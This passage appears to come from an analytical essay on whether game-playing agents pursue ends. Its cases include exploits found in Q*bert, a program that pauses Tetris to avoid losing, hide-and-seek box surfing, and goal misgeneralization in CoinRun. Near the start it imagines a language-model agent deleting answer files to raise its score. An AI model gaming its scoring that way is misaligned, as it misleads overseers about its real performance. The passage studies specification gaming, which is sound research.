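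A single act is also weak evidence of a goal by Dennett's standard, which depends on successful predictions across many situations. If someone moved the answers, an observer who thought the GenProg candidate wanted a high score would predict that it would look for them, while one who knew only that it contained a command to delete a particular file would predict that it would try to delete the file at its old location and fail.

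A language-model agent might write that it will delete the answers to get a better score, and then delete them. The file would disappear just as it did under GenProg, and the scoring code would treat both cases the same way. But the agent's written plan is additional evidence about what produced the deletion, and the evolved program could not write one. Researchers could get further evidence in either case by moving the file. They could also leave it in place and tell the agent that the scoring no longer used it. If the agent then left the file alone, its earlier deletion was probably a means to the score.

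## A network that found a Q*bert bug and a program that paused Tetris

A program can choose an action because of its predicted results even if it can't write a plan. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy VII published software that chose actions this way in Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and never resumed. Five years later, researchers in Freiburg described a neural network that had found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert worth almost a million points. There is much better evidence that the exploit was a means in the case of Murphy's program, although the network's exploit looks cleverer.

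### Training by averaging the best players

In Q*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube he lands on, and tries to change them all before an enemy catches him. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks with about 1.7 million weights to play Q*bert and seven other Atari games. Each network receives four recent frames, covering about a quarter of a second, and picks the joystick action with the highest output. It has no other memory and no separate component that simulates what might happen next.

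The researchers trained the networks with an evolution strategy, a simple kind of algorithm from the 1970s. It starts from a single list of weights, θ. In each round it makes 798 offspring by adding small random numbers to all the weights, lets each offspring play one game and ranks them by score. It then averages the random changes that produced the best 50 and adds the result to θ:

θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀).

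Here ε₁ is the random change that produced the best offspring, ε₂ the change that produced the second best, and so on, and σ sets the size of the changes. The weights w₁ to w₅₀ add up to 1. Each wⱼ is proportional to ln 50.5 − ln j, so the best offspring gets about 8.2 per cent of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02 per cent.

The rule uses only the rank of each score, not its size. An offspring that happens to score a million points gets the same 8.2 per cent as one that beats its nearest rival by ten points. A lucky find therefore doesn't take over at once, and it spreads only if similar weights keep producing top scores.

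### Two exploits in one game

The network that found the bug completes the first level and then hops about, apparently at random. The platforms blink, and the network collects points until it reaches the time limit, without the game moving on to the second level. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000 points and add that the game's counter goes no higher than 99,999. The counter must therefore have restarted from zero about nine times in a game worth nearly a million. The network kept hopping after these resets, so a high number on the display was probably not its goal, if it had one.

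In an AtariAge forum thread started by LS650 (2018), a player called ChildOfCv later proposed a cause for the bug. The game stores the horizontal positions of objects in the pyramid's rows consecutively in memory, and the next byte holds the timer that ends the level. A known fault sometimes moves the snake, Coily, two squares at once. If this takes him below the bottom row, the game may keep writing his position into the timer, which then never reaches zero. ChildOfCv had not tested the theory. If it is right, the bug depends on where Coily is when the level ends, and a small difference in timing could prevent it.

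According to a BBC report, "AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game", people believed no human player had found the trick. But in another AtariAge thread, started by mckafka99 (2018), a player called FujiSkunk remembered setting off the bug fairly often. FujiSkunk would tug the joystick during the end-of-level bonus count, hoping to move as soon as the next level began. Another player, gsampson35, followed the network's pattern on a real console and posted a video of the result, which is evidence against the suspicion that the researchers' emulator caused the bug.

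If these players' accounts are accurate, gsampson35 used the moves as a means of triggering the bug, while FujiSkunk triggered it as a side effect of trying to get a quick start. The network may have triggered it without pursuing any goal.

Another network trained with the same algorithm stopped progressing through the level. When an enemy was right next to it, it jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the network lost a life by jumping but earned enough points for killing the enemy to get one back, so it could repeat the cycle. But Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, report that the game failed to count the jump as a lost life. FujiSkunk describes a similar trick in which the death doesn't count.

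MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games* (2018) called this jump "carefully planned suicide". For a person who had planned it, jumping would be a means of killing the enemy, which would in turn be a means of getting points. Losing a life, if the game counted it, would be a side effect, because the enemy follows in response to the jump, not the lost life. The extra life would be a means of continuing to play.

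A reflex could produce the same behaviour, since the network only needs to jump whenever an enemy is beside it at the edge. If someone changed the enemy so it no longer followed, the network would probably keep jumping. Its memory lasts a quarter of a second, which is too short to record that the last jump failed, and the same four frames always produce the same action.

Agents have also benefited from dying in other Atari games. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents in Road Runner that die at a precise moment on the first level to repeat part of it, which earns them more points than playing the harder second level. In *First return, then explore* (2020), agents playing Montezuma's Revenge gave up lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, because losing a life carried no penalty. They often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and another bug there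 kept them from going further. The researchers then ended each game at the first death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let games continue after a death so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives, which made the suicide loop possible.

### What 22 failures in 30 games show

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the network that had found the bug in 30 games. Its average score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The standard deviation is so large because the games fell into two groups. In 22 of them the network scored low. If those games averaged 5,000 points, the other eight must have averaged

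(30 × 263,242 − 22 × 5,000) / 8 ≈ 973,000,

which fits the researchers' description of the bug as worth close to a million.

The network's weights were the same in all 30 games. The games differed only at the start, when the researchers made the network do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that the standard software for such experiments was deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same game. If this was true here, the length of the delay determined the rest of the game. Picking one of 30 possible delays at random 30 times gives only about 19 different delays on average, so some of the games were probably exact repeats.

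In a deterministic game, an agent can reach a very high score by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. The network did use the screen, but its exploit may have worked similarly, with each picture triggering an action that led to another familiar picture, until a different delay put the snake somewhere else and interrupted the sequence. This is the most natural explanation of the 22 failures, because a network that robustly pursued the bug would have adjusted its moves to where the snake was.

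Still, failing in 22 of 30 runs doesn't rule out that the network was aiming for the blinking platforms every time. It might have represented them as an outcome but lacked the skill to bring them about from most starts.

The failure rate may also depend on when training stopped. Suppose that 8 in 30 of the 798 offspring, or about 213, trigger the bug in a given round. They outscore the rest, so the best 50 all come from this group. An offspring that could trigger the bug from every start would be nearly four times as likely to get into the group as one that succeeded from 8 starts in 30. Further training might therefore have made the exploit reliable just by adding habits, one for each position of the snake. So we can't tell from the success rate, whether high or low, if the network had an end.

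A better test would look at how the network responds when the trigger is about to fail. An experimenter could save the game shortly before a successful trigger, move the snake by one hop and let the frozen network continue. A network following a chain of habits would probably make its usual moves or fall into some other routine, while one pursuing the bug, even clumsily, should change its moves in ways that tend to bring the snake back into position. The experimenter could repeat this with the snake moved in different directions, each of which would need a different correction. The direction of the network's corrections would be informative even when they failed.

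This test needs two controls. First, the experimenter would check that the network can make the correcting moves, for example by finding them elsewhere in its play. Otherwise their absence could again reflect a lack of skill. Second, as with the boat, the experimenter would make an equally noticeable change to the picture that doesn't affect the trigger.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposes a simpler test called sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which disrupts memorised sequences. But a network could pass with good reflexes alone, so passing would show only that it responds to what is on the screen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report neither kind of test on the network that found the bug.

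### A program that tries out its futures

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs. One derives an objective from a short recording of a person playing, and the other searches for button presses that increase it. Murphy presented the work at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the software is real and works as he describes.

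The Nintendo console had 2,048 bytes of general memory, in which games stored values such as the score, the level and the player's position. Murphy assumed that winning means some of these bytes go up. His first program ignores the picture and sound and looks for bytes that increased while the person was playing.

A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. When Mario moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level number falls from 4 to 1 although he has advanced. The program therefore compares lists of bytes the way a dictionary orders words, by the first byte that differs, so (2, 1) ranks above (1, 4). It produces many such lists and uses each as a separate objective, giving more weight to those whose values were much higher at the end of the recording than at the beginning.

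The second program plays the game in an emulator, which can save the console's state and return to it. It keeps 40 "futures", sequences of button presses lasting up to about 13 seconds. To choose its next ten frames, or a sixth of a second of play, it takes the opening of each future as a candidate. It plays each candidate in turn, runs all 40 futures from there, records which objectives have risen by the end of each future, and rewinds. After as many as 1,600 simulated continuations, it commits to the candidate that led to the largest total gains. It also replaces the worst futures, some with altered copies of the best one. Murphy needed about an hour of computing for 16 seconds of play.

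The program was terrible at Tetris. Placing a piece immediately earns a few points, which probably counted as progress, so the program piled the pieces up without packing them together and never completed a line. As the pile neared the top, some of its futures began to include the end of the game. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, the program pressed Start to pause it and left it paused. Start was among its moves because the person in the recording had pressed it to get through the menus.

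### Why the pause was a means

Murphy doesn't list the values that led to the pause in Tetris. The program also paused Bubble Bobble, and he suggests that pausing there probably looked like modest progress because some bytes, such as the position in the music, kept advancing. The following numbers are invented to show how this could work.

Suppose that letting the next piece fall ends the game in all 40 futures and raises no objective, so it scores 0. If the program pauses instead, the game stays paused in 30 futures, and each gains 0.1 from the music. In the other 10, the program presses Start again, loses and gains nothing. Pausing scores 3 in total, so the program pauses.

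If the objectives rose by 0.5 whenever the game ended, the program would let the piece fall, because that would score 40 × 0.5 = 20, while pausing would score 30 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.5 = 8. It would make this switch without being retrained or rewritten, because it chooses by simulating possible futures and comparing their scores. The pause therefore passes the counterfactual test on the frozen reading. It was a means of keeping the game from ending, which was a means of keeping the bytes rising.

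Losing mattered only through its effect on the bytes, so it is slightly misleading to say that the program paused because it didn't want to lose. In Super Mario Bros. the same program finished a difficult level and almost immediately jumped into an easily avoidable pit. Murphy thinks it did so because the number of lives wasn't part of the objective and going back one screen was only a small setback.

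Murphy also saw the behaviour change when he corrected a mistake in the objective. His code had given too much weight to objectives that were already high at the start of the recording. With the faulty weights, Mario jumped on to a ledge to collect coins and stayed in the dead end until time ran out. After the correction, Mario collected the coins, jumped down almost immediately and finished the level. Chance may have contributed, since the search is partly random and Murphy had tried the new version only about three times. But if the stored objective is a represented end, we would expect changing it to redirect the program's actions.

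To use pausing as a means, the program only needed to select it because of an outcome it led to. The emulator supplied the outcomes, and the objectives ranked them. The program could do this without understanding Tetris. It didn't represent what the blocks looked like or why people try to complete lines, and it had no words for pausing or losing.

Another objection is that the end belonged to Murphy, who wrote the search. He decided that the program should make bytes go up, but he wanted it to play well and didn't decide that it should pause Tetris. The program's end also differed from his by Dennett's standard. An observer who assumed that the program wanted to play Tetris well would have predicted its moves badly, but one who knew its objectives could have made sense of both the careless stacking and the pause.

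The program's poor play also confirms that a lack of skill is only weak evidence that a system isn't pursuing an end. Murphy judged its piece placement worse than random, yet it explicitly compared predicted outcomes before every move.

### Where the selection takes place

Both systems use a search that generates random variations, keeps the ones that score best and varies them again. Chrabaszcz and colleagues applied it to a network's weights between games. The finished network compared no outcomes while playing and only mapped pictures to joystick movements. Murphy's program searches over possible button presses while it plays, before it commits to any of them, so the outcomes it compares help explain the move it then makes.

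This also affects what would happen if someone fixed the loopholes. If the Atari game's timer worked properly, the frozen network would presumably make the same moves and get an ordinary score. If the Start button no longer paused Tetris, the simulations in Murphy's program would show that pressing it didn't help, and the program would choose another move, though possibly none would save it.

The Q*bert network had 1.7 million weights and could still have learned to look ahead, as some trained game-playing systems appear to have done. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't look for this, and the network's behaviour can be explained without it, so its exploits were more likely neither means nor side effects.

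Whether an exploit is a means or neither therefore doesn't follow from whether the system is a language model. Murphy's program had no language, yet its pause was a means in a plain sense. A language model that repeated a trick because training had rewarded it, without any outcome guiding the choice, would be closer to the Atari network.

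## Hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes

In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated players in hide-and-seek, and some of the seekers learned to ride boxes across the floor and jump into the hiders' shelters. Riding a box takes several actions in the right order, and none of them improves the score until the seeker sees someone. Box riding therefore looks more like a means than anything the Q*bert network did, but a seeker could have learned it without representing any outcome.

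### Six stages from one reward

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. A player could push itself in any direction, turn, grab a nearby object or lock it in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each player's network received the positions and velocities of whatever was in front of the player and in its line of sight, and had a memory of earlier moments.

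A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything, so the hiders had time to run away or rearrange the arena. At each later step, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Players also lost 10 points if they strayed too far outside the arena, but no part of the reward depended directly on boxes or ramps.

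The two teams trained by playing each other, so whenever one improved, the other had a new problem to solve.

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
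| 5 | Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box they aren't using before they build | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. All of these counts are rough, and elsewhere Baker and colleagues put the fourth stage at 132 million games. They had expected that stage to be the final one, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

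### How a player can ride a box

The locked ramps were far from the shelters, but seekers could still climb them. A seeker dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped on to the box and grabbed it from above. The seeker then moved towards the shelter with the box underneath it and jumped in.

This wouldn't work with a real box. A person standing on a crate can push himself forwards only by pushing the crate backwards with the same force. If he is also holding on to the crate, the two forces cancel and neither moves. In the simulator, a player's movement action applied a force *F* to the player without pushing back on anything, even when the player was off the ground. For a player of mass *m* holding a box of mass *M*, with friction *f* between the box and the floor, the two accelerate together at

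a = (F − f) / (m + M),

as long as *F* is greater than *f*.

Sims's swimmers gained energy because the simulator calculated motion inaccurately. In hide-and-seek, the fault was in the movement rule, which the designers had written without considering a player that stands on a box while holding it. Whether "box surfing", as the researchers call it, counts as specification gaming is debatable. The seekers did find the hiders, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that the discovery was exciting. But Baker and colleagues also list surfing among the unwanted behaviours they hope future environments will prevent.

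Other exploits broke the simulated physics more plainly. In its post about the experiment, OpenAI wrote that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways, and the technology news site Packt Hub summarised the examples. Hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly, before the designers penalised leaving the arena. Other hiders removed the ramps from the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact. According to Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, they pushed the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles. Seekers also learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to an OpenAI tweet quoted by The Sociable.

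### Whether the players acted intentionally

Baker and colleagues write that agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". On this description, the hiders built the shelter as a means of staying out of sight, which was their end, and locked the spare boxes as a means of keeping seekers from riding them into it.

The behaviour gives this description some support. Surfing works only if the seeker carries out the steps in order, and the early steps take it away from the hiders. Hiders lock boxes while the seekers still can't move, so they aren't reacting to an approaching seeker. A hider that locks a box at timestep 10 gets no reward until timestep 97.

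The players also coped with varied layouts, which would defeat a memorised sequence of moves. When Baker and colleagues trained them with random walls and starting positions, all six strategies appeared. With fixed positions, no walls and one player on each side, the players did not get past the second stage. When the researchers tested trained players, without further training, in games with up to six hiders, up to four ramps or extra boxes, the hiders' reward fell only gradually.

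A learned chain of responses, in which each action creates the situation that triggers the next, would explain all of this equally well. A loose box and a locked ramp would trigger dragging the box to the ramp, a box beside the ramp would trigger climbing, and standing on the box would trigger grabbing it and heading for the shelter. The network receives the positions of objects, so a response such as "move towards the box" works in any layout. Hiders also receive a countdown of the preparation phase, so the time left and an unlocked ramp in view could together trigger locking, without any prediction about what seekers would do later.

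Psychologists have had the same dispute about animals. Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach food, which looked like insight. Robert Epstein and his colleagues later trained pigeons in separate sessions to push a box to a target and to climb on a fixed box to peck a picture of a banana. The pigeons combined the two habits when they needed both. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* raises the possibility that crows that use one tool to get another are also combining habits they learned separately. But *The irreconcilability of insight* argues that some animal cases can't be reduced to learned associations.

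Box surfing gives less reason to suspect insight than the pigeons' behavior did. The seekers already used ramps by the third stage, and they played roughly another 280 million games before they began surfing. The pigeons combined their two habits without any training on the combination.

It would be stronger evidence of a goal if one trained player reached the same outcome by different routes. The hiders kept ramps from the seekers in different ways. They locked them at the edge of the arena or pushed them through its walls, and in a simpler arena where ramps couldn't be locked, they pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. But the players in the simpler arena had trained there, so their solution doesn't show that they wanted the ramp out of the seekers' reach, only that training finds whichever route is available.

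The same problem affects a version of the game in which hiders could also earn points by eating while hidden. They built their shelters around the food, which fits the idea that shelters were a means, but they had trained with the food reward from the start. To run a counterfactual test on a frozen policy, researchers could wall in the seekers where the hiders could detect it, then check whether the hiders still built shelters. If they did, they might be following a habit or might not have recognised that they were already safe.

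### The critic as a possible end

Each player's policy trained alongside a critic, a separate network that predicted future reward. The policy received only what its player could detect, while the critic received the position of everything in the arena. After each action, the training process compared the critic's predictions before and after it:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the reward the critic predicts from situation s, s′ is the next situation, r is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount, which Baker and colleagues set at 0.998. When δ is positive, things have turned out better than predicted, and training makes the action more likely.

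Suppose the critic predicts 20 points for the hiders while a ramp is loose and 50 once it is locked. (These numbers are invented.) During the preparation phase r is 0, so for the step that locks the ramp

δ = 0 + 0.998 × 50 − 20 = 29.9.

Training can therefore strengthen the locking immediately, long before the hiders earn anything.

Training also credits an action for later surprises, but multiplies that credit by 0.998 × 0.95, or about 0.948, for every step of delay. A surprise 90 steps later counts for less than 1 per cent of its size. Most of the credit for an early lock must therefore come through the critic's predictions. Consistent with this, when Baker and colleagues gave the critic only what the player could detect, training with the same amount of computing never got beyond the third stage.

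So the delayed payoff is weak evidence that the hiders had foresight, because the critic made the prediction of later reward that training required.

One can argue that the critic's predictions nevertheless gave the players an end. Hiders lock ramps because the critic predicted more reward when the ramps were locked, and a critic with different predictions would have trained the hiders to behave differently. Baker and colleagues describe the policy network and the critic as two parts of an agent's policy, and Kenton and colleagues find an agent that pursues reward when they treat the two networks as one. People also count habits as purposeful, as when someone fastens her seat belt to stay safe without thinking about crashes.

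But she also still wants to be safe, and this can override the habit. If she gets into a parked car to fetch her bag, she can leave the belt alone. The trained hider's critic has no such influence on its moves. If someone deleted the critic after training or altered its predictions, the hider would make exactly the same moves. By the standard that changing a represented end redirects behaviour, the critic's prediction isn't an end of the trained hider.

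A prediction of reward is also not a goal by itself, just as forecasting rain isn't wanting it. The prediction guides training towards reward because the training rule strengthens actions with a positive δ. If the rule weakened them instead, the same critic would help train players to lose. If there is a goal, it belongs to the critic and the training rule together. The first argument is therefore right about the system while it trains, but it doesn't show that a finished player locks ramps to get reward.

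A policy could still have learned an internal representation of being hidden. Chen, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Hide and Seek*, looked for something similar in a separate game with fixed obstacles and a seeker that followed a simple program. They trained a classifier to tell, from activity inside the hider's network, whether the seeker could see the hider. For hiders trained with random maps and a less predictable seeker, the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for an untrained network.

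The network therefore had information about whether the agent was visible, but it may not have used that information to choose actions. In Chen and colleagues' design, the policy and the critic share their first layers, so the network might have encoded the information because it helped the critic predict reward. Even if the policy did use it, the agent could have had a reflex to turn away when visible rather than a plan to get out of sight, since both need the same information.

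Another of their hiders, which could move faster and earned a bonus for being out of sight, survived for 406 steps on average, against 35 for a random player. But the classifier was right only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an untrained network. A hider can apparently avoid capture fairly well without an easily detected representation of whether it is hidden, though a simple classifier can miss information that a network stores in a complicated form.

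### Using boxes for something else

If the players understood boxes as tools, they should learn new uses for them with a little practice. Baker and colleagues tested this with five single-player tasks that used the same kinds of objects and actions. They gave the hide-and-seek policy a new final layer with random weights and trained it further on each task. For comparison, they also trained a policy from scratch and one that had first learned to explore. During that earlier training, the exploring policy received a reward of 0.1/√N the Nth time it reached a situation, so the reward fell from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

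Object counting worked differently. There the researchers froze the policy and trained only a classifier that read its memory.

| Test | What the player had to do | Result for hide-and-seek players |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Remember how many of six boxes had gone behind the walls on each side | Slightly worse than the explorer |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
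| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes could be locked | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as training from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The shelter result is the most surprising, because the players had spent millions of games building shelters. OpenAI concluded that they had a "latent skill" for placing objects precisely, but that a little training wasn't enough for them to use it in other contexts. Baker and colleagues attribute this to representations that are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". For example, if the network's handling of boxes is mixed up with its responses to seekers and the countdown, further training can't easily reuse one without the others. The researchers suspect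 that the players did better on some tasks because they could reuse what they had learned to detect, and that the other tasks required reusing skills.

Comparing policies from different stages further weakens the claim of general understanding. On the two construction tasks, a policy from the first stage, before any player had learned to use tools, did about as well as later ones. The players did get better at remembering where they had been, and in lock and return the final policy scored 20 per cent higher than the first.

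These tests are weaker evidence about what the players represented during hide-and-seek. Replacing the final layer breaks the connection between what a network represents and how it acts, and the new tasks had no seekers or preparation phase. A hider might represent a box as something that blocks a seeker's view and still be slow to learn to enclose a cylinder. So the tests are evidence against a general understanding of boxes as tools, but they don't settle whether boxes were a means within the game. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the players seemed humanlike but that their knowledge might not be organised in a humanlike way.

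*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS lab, describes a version of the experiment with pretrained agents that already had general knowledge of tools. They played one against one, saw only generated first-person images, and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they wrote down lessons for the next round. Hiders were building shelters from panels by the fourth round, and seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by the tenth. The report warns against comparing this directly with the millions of games played in 2019, because the agents in those games had started from random weights.

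In one of the games, a seeker's leap from the ramp fell short of the wall, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. This correction is better evidence that the ramp was a means than a successful first climb would have been, because the seeker changed its behavior to fit the way it had failed. But a single highlighted attempt is weak evidence, and a player could also learn to move a ramp by reflex after a failed jump.

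## Trained game agents found to represent goals and plans

Several research groups have looked inside game-playing networks, and some of their results suggest that a network can represent a goal without language. None of the agents they studied was gaming its specification. The rewards matched what the designers wanted, and the agents either did the task or failed at it. The results are relevant here because they show what reinforcement learning can produce in networks similar to those behind the classic exploits.

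### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a computer-generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still getting past the obstacles on the way.

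This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly even on the reward as written, unlike one that games its specification.

An agent may also collect a coin just because the coin is in its way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became far better at pursuing the coin when just 2 per cent of their training levels had it in a random place.

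Every training level ended in a wall next to the coin, so the agents might have been heading for the wall. The researchers tested this by letting an agent pass through it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the critic, which predicts reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The policy and the critic had therefore learned to favour different things, which is another reason not to treat a critic's prediction as the policy's goal.

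Moving right may not have been an end either. A policy can press "right" and jump over obstacles without representing anywhere it is going. Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour in a way that doesn't require such a representation. For an observed path τ, they compare p_agt(τ), its probability if the system is pursuing some goal, with p_dev(τ), its probability if the system is following an arbitrary policy. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if

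p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

One method, like Dennett's standard, assesses a system by how well a goal predicts its behaviour. In a small grid world, it gave a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.0674 for a memorised route that failed from a new starting point.

Another of their games shows how an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

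The agent was rewarded for opening chests, and collecting keys was only a means of doing so. The trained policy may have come to treat collecting keys as an end, or the sight of a key may have triggered movement towards it. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. This looks more like a response to the sight of keys, although an agent that represented having more keys as an end could also have mistaken the displayed keys for keys in the maze.

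Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test of intention to CoinRun. They conclude that the standard agent did not intend to get the coin, because it kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was available sooner. An agent trained on varied coin positions stopped travelling to the end when it could get a coin earlier, so by their test it did intend to get the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

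The negative verdict is plausible, but the experiment did not apply the test cleanly. Ward and colleagues describe the coin as directly in front of the agent, whereas Langosco and colleagues report placing it at random. Making a coin available also doesn't guarantee the outcome, since the agent still has to pick it up and may not have recognised a coin away from the end wall. The positive verdict is also open to doubt, because a reflex that steers towards any visible coin would produce the same behaviour as a represented goal of getting one. Telling the two apart requires evidence from inside the network.

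### Channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

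The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they called the decision square. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, and a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent choosing the best route, because it has to follow the corridors. The agent seemed more attracted to cheese that was close in a straight line, though the researchers were cautious about whether this distance was a cause.

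They then looked for a representation of the cheese's location inside the network. About halfway through its 15 main layers, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers inspected the channels and found 11 in which the high values moved when they moved the cheese.

A channel could track the cheese's location without influencing where the agent goes. To test for influence, the researchers recorded the values of the 11 channels while the network processed one maze, then inserted them while it processed another. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

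The 11 per cent serves as a control. If the transplant had merely disrupted the network, the position of the cheese wouldn't have made such a difference. But the control produced some changes too, so the channels evidently have some influence unrelated to the cheese's position. The effects also looked weaker in a separate test that covered every free square in 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese's position was random and 0.88 per cent when it matched. Transplanting 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by about half a per cent in both cases. Averaging over all squares may hide larger changes at the few where the agent has a real choice.

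The most striking experiment changed a single activation. The researchers chose one of the 11 channels and set the value at one point on its grid to +5.5. The agent often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this effect with a score for each target square, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions on the shortest path to it:

P_path = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

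Here p₁ is the probability of the correct first move and t is the number of moves. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after edits to all 11. If every move on a ten-step path had these probabilities, the agent would go straight to its target 1.3 per cent of the time with the one-channel edit (0.647¹⁰) and 2.6 per cent with all 11. Targets far from the usual route to the top right were especially hard to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also have used information about the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

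### Whether tracking an object is enough

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but the channels may represent only where the cheese is. A person can see cheese without wanting it, and making her see it in the wrong place would send her there only if she already wanted it. The same doubt arose about Sims's creatures that swam towards a light.

Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments supports this objection. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. When they subtracted this difference during play, the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. In many mazes it behaved just as it did when the researchers hid the cheese, so the subtraction probably kept the network from detecting the cheese rather than removing a desire for it. Adding the difference did not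 make the agent seek cheese more.

In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if either doesn't match the basket, the shopper has to change what is in the basket, whereas the detective has to correct his list. Perception is like the detective's list because it should match how things are, while an end is like the shopper's because it guides changes to how things are.

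A state is an end only if it represents an outcome that may not have happened yet, such as the agent being at the cheese, and the policy selects actions that lead to that outcome. A state that only indicates where something is does not qualify. If someone blocks one route, the policy should select different actions that lead to the same outcome. Ideally, an experimenter could also change which outcome the agent pursues without changing what it perceives.

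The maze agent partly meets this standard. After an edit, it often found its way through the corridors to a distant place, which takes more than a direct connection between a sensor and a fin. But it might have chosen each turn separately, without representing its arrival. The network also detected cheese that the agent didn't pursue, so whatever made the agent choose between the cheese and the corner would be a better candidate for an end than the channels that located the cheese.

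The researchers found one way to influence this choice. They opened a path further into the top right of a maze and recorded how the network's activations changed. Adding this change in activations during play made the agent more likely to go to the corner. They suggest that it raised the priority of going there, but it may have made the network respond as if it had detected an open path. If the change simply controlled a priority, subtracting it might be expected to make the agent avoid the corner, but it did not.

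### Plans for moving boxes

Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes on to four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a type of recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A recurrent network keeps a memory from one move to the next.

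The network has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, it runs through all the layers three times, updating the stored numbers on every pass, or tick. It can therefore continue a calculation that it began several moves earlier. Unlike Murphy's program, it had no built-in simulator or procedure for trying out moves, so any ability to plan had to come from training on reward.

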